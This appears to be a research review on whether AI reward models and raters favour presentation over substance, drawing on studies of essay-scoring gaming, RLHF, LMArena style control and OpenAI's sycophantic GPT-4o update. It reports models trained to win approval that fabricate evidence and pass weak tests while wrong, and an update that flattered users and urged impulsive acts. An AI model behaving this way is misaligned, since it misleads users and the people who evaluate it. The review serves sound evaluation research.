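Long before language models could write essays, researchers in educational testing compared human and automatic scores on essays meant to mislead the scoring program. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) tested e-rater, which scores essays for exams such as the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. According to a booklet from NCTE, an association of English teachers, the researchers invited experts in writing, linguistics, testing and software to submit essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than the essays deserved. Human readers scored the same essays and agreed with each other to within one point 92% of the time, so their scores were a fairly stable standard.

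According to the abstract, e-rater may fail to score accurately if it is the only scorer in a high-stakes exam. In *’Tis hard to say, if greater Want of Skill*, Klapheke reports second-hand that the writers got higher scores from e-rater than human readers would give, but failed to get lower ones. If so, it was easier to trick the program into scoring essays too high than too low. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that later versions of the program flag essays of this kind.

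That didn't remove every gap. ETS, the organisation behind e-rater, has since found that the program gives AI-generated essays higher scores than human raters do, which it attributes to polished language that doesn't always come with strong reasoning. Nobody generated those essays to deceive the program, so they are closer to what an ordinary rewriter produces.

The 2001 design can't measure a reward gain because each essay was newly written, with no original to compare it with. It shows only that the final score was too high, which could be due to content as much as presentation.

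### When readers like the rewrite more

Automatic scores can also undervalue rewriting. In grammar correction, a system can fix a sentence with as few changes as possible or rewrite it in more natural English. Older measures compare the result with a reference correction, so they tend to penalise a good rewrite for using different words.

Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, tested automatic measures against an existing set of human comparisons. On pairs comparing the output of a rewriting system with that of a conventional one, ERRANT, a common measure, agreed with people 39.8% of the time, while the researchers' own reward model, trained for the task, agreed 73.3% of the time.

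Three language-model judges produced the training labels for that reward model, so Ryu and colleagues checked whether the judges had favoured rewrites too much. Four people compared 100 pairs of corrections. Among the pairs where a rewrite competed with another kind of correction and at least three people agreed, people preferred the rewrite 83.3% of the time, while the judges preferred it 66.7% of the time.

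However, the paper's other figures imply that there were only 12 such pairs, so people chose the rewrite 10 times and the judges 8 times. This is mild evidence that the judges had no strong bias towards rewrites, but 12 pairs are far too few to show that the judges undervalued them. The original sentences also contained errors, and readers have more to gain from rewriting a faulty sentence than from polishing an answer that was already clear.

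### Which edits readers value

The evidence that a rewrite improves quality is strongest for corrections of language errors. People's grades for grammar kept rising with the judge's in the essay study, and readers of corrected sentences mostly liked fluent rewrites. So when fixing spelling or grammar raises the reward, at least part of the gain is probably deserved.

A reward gain from added jargon is probably undeserved when the question comes from a general user. People disliked the jargon, and the reward models' scores didn't match their choices. Specialists might judge it differently, and the rewriting instruction asked for text suited to a technical audience.

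The results on formatting conflict. People chose the more structured version in about 89.5% of pairs in one study, but the markdown version in only 57% in the other. The majority vote explains a little of the difference, since it would turn an individual preference of 80% into about 89.5%. The questions also differed, and a request for a "more structured" answer may improve the order of the points as well as their layout. In the appendix of Bharadwaj and colleagues, the printed instruction for turning structured answers back into plain ones asks GPT-4o to remove flattery. This is probably a copying mistake, but it leaves some doubt about what the plain versions looked like. Until someone repeats the comparison, an experimenter can't assume that formatting does or doesn't deserve the extra reward it gets.

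Reward models and people often preferred different versions when the versions differed in length or vagueness, but we don't know how much of this disagreement came from presentation.

No study here combines everything that a full test requires:

| Study | What gave the score | Did anyone write or revise for a high score? | Was the content checked claim by claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Reward models and judges | No | No check reported |
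| Soumik | Judges | No | No check reported |
| Pan and colleagues | Judge | Yes | No, and some revisions added content |
| Ryu and colleagues | Judges and a reward model | No | No, but people compared faithfulness |
| Powers and colleagues | Essay-scoring program | Yes, in some essays | Not applicable, as there were no originals |

In the missing experiment, researchers would generate several rewrites of each answer, discard those that changed a claim, and ask people to compare the remaining rewrite with the highest reward to the original. Selecting for reward could make the results worse than those for single rewrites.

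A smaller study could use the code and data that Bharadwaj and colleagues have published. It could check the jargon pairs claim by claim, drop those in which the content changed, and compare the size of each remaining reward gain with people's choices. That would give a first estimate of the backed share for one kind of edit, though the edits would still not have been selected for raising reward.

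## When the raters are swayed by presentation too

Suppose the honey rewrite gains 0.8 points and 69% of raters choose it, exactly as the reward model predicted. The backed share is then 1, so the comparison shows no gap. But the raters may have chosen the rewrite because its assured tone made it look more accurate, although both versions make the same claims. If the people whose choices trained the reward model made the same mistake, its scores match their preferences but still mismeasure quality.

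Now suppose a second group of raters gets a note with the pair. It explains that both versions make the same claims and that someone has checked them all. Only 55% of this group choose the rewrite, which corresponds to a gain of 0.2. If we take the informed choice as the measure of quality and write Δ*V* for the gain implied by the unaided choices, the gap splits into two parts:

$$\Delta R - \Delta Q = (\Delta R - \Delta V) + (\Delta V - \Delta Q)$$

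Here the first bracket is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 and the second is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the whole error comes from the raters. If only 55% had chosen the rewrite without the note, the same 0.6 would have been the reward model's error. More training comparisons may help a reward model that predicts its raters' choices poorly, but they won't help one that accurately predicts the choices of raters swayed by presentation.

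### Three things to measure

A first-glance preference is what someone picks after reading both versions once. A considered judgement is what the same person would pick after checking the claims with enough time and the right sources. The effect on the user is whether the person who asked understood the answer and then did the sensible thing.

Quality, as defined here, is closest to the effect on the user. Reward models often learn from something closer to the first glance.

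A rater's quick preference can predict a response's effect on the reader better than a considered judgement does. Someone with a burnt hand reads in a hurry, so a rater who quickly prefers the version that opens with cold water may be a better guide to what helps them than an expert who reads both versions slowly and finds the same advice in each.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone hides mistakes. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Two further instructions varied how complex the language was. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the 1,500 answers, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. To estimate the true error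 rates, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, although the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68.

That correlation is hard to interpret because the instructions changed more than the tone. One model given the cautious instruction answered a question about how to make sloe gin by saying it didn't know much about sloe gin, then explained ordinary gin instead. A rater would be right to mark that answer down. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether assertiveness makes answers seem better or good answers seem assertive.

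The result about missed errors is stronger because the crowdworkers and the researchers judged the same texts. But the researchers knew what they were testing, and the errors in assertive answers may simply have been harder to spot.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a language model is trained to win human approval. In a reading task, the model got a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

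For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chat models. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest of the benchmark's own tests, because a pilot study had found that raters mostly wrote a few simple tests. Raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose:

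| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, public votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

(The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

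The raters worked at least as hard on programs written after training, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540 before training) and writing slightly more tests. In one printed example, a program from the trained model passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test a rater tried.

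Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems in the reading task. The training program had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the language model couldn't learn from them to answer correctly. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. When they re-ran the original set-up, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

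They then repeated the training for the reward model based on public votes, using a newer language model and giving both models the full passage. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%. The newer language model learned little with the shortened passages, though its correctness didn't fall as the reward rose.

In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers replied that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates real raters who have no time to check a long text.

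Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three settings. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had also lost text. They didn't repeat the human study, so their critique doesn't change the finding that raters accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers, whatever produced those answers. It does cast doubt on how often ordinary training would produce them. The repeat experiment also suggests that much depends on what the reward model can check, since training improved correctness once the model could compare an argument with the passage.

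Neither version of the experiment tests presentation, because the trained models made up statistics and quotations to support wrong answers. A made-up statistic is a new claim, so a content check would reject it. The study shows a gap between quick approval and correctness, but not how much of that gap rewording alone could produce.

### A chat model tuned for votes

Visitors to LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks models by these votes. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it cited a score of 1417 on the site for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. That version ranked second. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users of the public release soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers seen in the voting.

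LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it changed its rules. AiNews reported that the public version, once ranked separately, came below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The site already had a way to adjust for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added differences in style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

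$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma z)}} \qquad z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

Here *s* is a model's strength and γ measures how much votes depend on relative length. Dividing by the total makes answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal (|*z*| = 0.02), while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different (|*z*| = 0.33). The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. With this adjustment, the experimental Llama 4 fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

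In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025) added tone and emojis to the style features they controlled for. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, and the experimental Llama 4 was among the models that dropped in rank under the new controls. Length had more than five times the weight of any other feature. The weight for emojis was close to zero and slightly negative, so emojis, the most conspicuous part of the experimental model's style, probably didn't win it votes.

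We can't tell from the votes whether presentation fooled the voters, because the models being compared gave answers with different content. Longer answers may explain more, and if they do, the adjustment takes away points that a model earned. It also leaves some unearned points in place if voters respond to features nobody counted. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang mention the first problem, noting that working through a hard question step by step makes an answer both longer and better. They call their analysis observational and hope to run randomised trials. Reber and colleagues' rewriting experiments give another reason for caution, since the effect of length looked much larger when they compared existing answers than when they rewrote them.

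The case does show that a developer can tune a model for votes and get it ranked far above the version the developer releases. A developer can also gain some of that advantage by selection alone. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies tested models privately on the site and published only selected scores, while LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes some of the paper's claims. Where this happens, picking the best-scoring of several variants selects for voters' errors, just as picking the highest-scoring rewrite selects for a reward model's errors.

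### An update that users liked

In the same month, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update from people who were using its answers, not just voting on them. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

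One of the training changes added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signs from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

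In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later committed to blocking releases because of expert concerns, even when user tests look good.

This is good evidence that approval in the moment can favor worse responses, but it is little evidence about presentation, because telling someone that an impulsive plan is a good idea is a different claim from telling them to wait. OpenAI also made several changes in the same update and published no figures that would separate the effect of the thumbs-up reward from the effects of the others.

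Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters chose the flattering version only about half the time, but they were judging answers to other people's questions, so the flattery wasn't aimed at them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which raters tended to favour answers that matched the user's beliefs, so outside raters can be swayed too. Still, experimenters who test a warmer or more flattering tone should recruit people who have the question themselves.

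### Is an informed preference the same as quality?

One view is that if readers prefer the rewrite and know what they are choosing, an experimenter has no grounds for denying that it is better. The person who asked is usually the best judge of an answer's quality, and pleasant, well-organised prose is part of what they wanted. An expert who overrules them may only be substituting a different taste, which may suit fewer people.

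People who hold the opposing view take a preference as evidence of quality, but that evidence can be misleading. Hosking and colleagues write, "A *pleasing* response is not necessarily a *useful* one." Someone may like an answer because it sounds knowledgeable and never find out that it was wrong.

These positions partly agree, because the first defends only informed preferences. A reader who chose the honey rewrite because it seemed more accurate was mistaken about a fact, and both sides can agree that this choice shouldn't count. A fairly direct test is to tell raters what the checks found and let them choose again. If they no longer prefer the rewrite, their preference depended on the mistake.

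The two views still disagree about preferences that readers keep after learning more. Suppose readers prefer a warm version of some medical advice even after learning that people who read it were slower to call a doctor. The warm version is better for them on the first view but not on the second. No rater study can settle which view is right, so researchers have to state which one they take when they define "better" at the start.

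Most practical disputes don't reach that question, because they concern votes from people who weren't informed. Wen and colleagues point out that public feedback often comes from untrained, anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on it. When an answer is long or technical, there is little reason to treat a preference formed in a minute as informed.

### Remedies and what they cost

**Questions with checkable answers** let an experimenter measure whether a new presentation makes readers better or worse at telling right from wrong. The trick is to rewrite wrong answers as well as right ones. For the honey question, a wrong answer might be that solid honey has gone off and belongs in the bin. Separate groups of readers see the plain and the assured version of each answer and say whether they believe it. With invented results:

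| | Plain version | Assured version |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who believe the right answer | 80% | 86% |
| Readers who believe the wrong answer | 40% | 55% |

The assured tone has made readers worse at telling the two apart, since the difference in belief falls from 40 points to 31. But whether it leaves them with more false beliefs depends on how often the AI system is right. If a fraction *p* of its answers are right, the tone adds 6*p* points of correct belief and costs 15(1 − *p*) points, so it does net harm only when *p* is below about 71%. For a system that is right 90% of the time, readers would end up with more correct beliefs, not fewer. (This treats believing a falsehood and doubting a truth as equally bad, which for medical advice they may not be.)

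An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 55% requires about 170 readers per version. The larger limitation is that many questions people ask have no agreed answer. Correctness is also only part of quality. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on correctness alone, its answers in the reading task improved but its explanations were generally unconvincing, and raters often chose "not sure".

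Expert raters catch more errors, but presentation can still sway them. In the same study, the researchers screened the 45 raters they had hired for the reading task, kept 35, and paid them $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. These raters still accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o but couldn't say exactly what it was, and the company set their doubts aside. For the honey answers, a food scientist would add little beyond checking the claim about spoilage.

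**Time and sources** help more directly. A 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so raters with three minutes had to judge much of the argument by how it sounded. Careful judgements take longer, but a rewrite study can reduce the work. Both versions make the same claims, so one person can check the claims once and give every rater the result, as the note does in the honey example. This takes a few minutes per question, however many raters there are. But real users don't get such a note, so the study measures what informed readers prefer and doesn't show how the answer affects uninformed ones.

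Collecting separate ratings of content and presentation takes almost no effort, but raters find it hard to keep the two apart. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues included answers that the same model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant. Their bad overall impression also led them to mark the answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the request.

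If a rewrite has passed the content check, but 40% of raters call the assured version more accurate and 15% say the same of the plain one, the difference measures how far the tone swayed them. It's safer to use this difference as a warning than to subtract it from the overall preference, because we don't know how much each rater's choice depended on perceived accuracy.

**Testing what readers understood or could do** comes closest to measuring quality. Each reader sees only one version of the honey answer, then says without looking back what they would do with a solid jar, how they would make it runny, and what they would do if it also smelled sour. The last question matters because both versions say "usually", and a reader who took in that word should hesitate. If 20% of those who read the plain version would eat the sour-smelling honey, and 30% of those who read the assured one would, the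 assured version is worse in a way that a preference vote would not reveal.

An experiment needs about 290 readers per version to have the same 80% chance of detecting such a difference. The experimenter also has to decide which outcomes matter, and a better score on one may come with a worse score on another, for instance if the assured version is quicker to read. Because these results aren't in the units of the Bradley–Terry formula, they can show whether the rewrite helped or harmed readers but don't give a backed share.

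An experimenter with a small budget should start by giving the note to a random half of the raters. If both groups prefer the rewrite equally often, mistaken beliefs about accuracy probably didn't cause the preference. If raters with the note prefer the rewrite less often, outcome tests are worth paying for, beginning with the questions where a misunderstanding could hurt someone.
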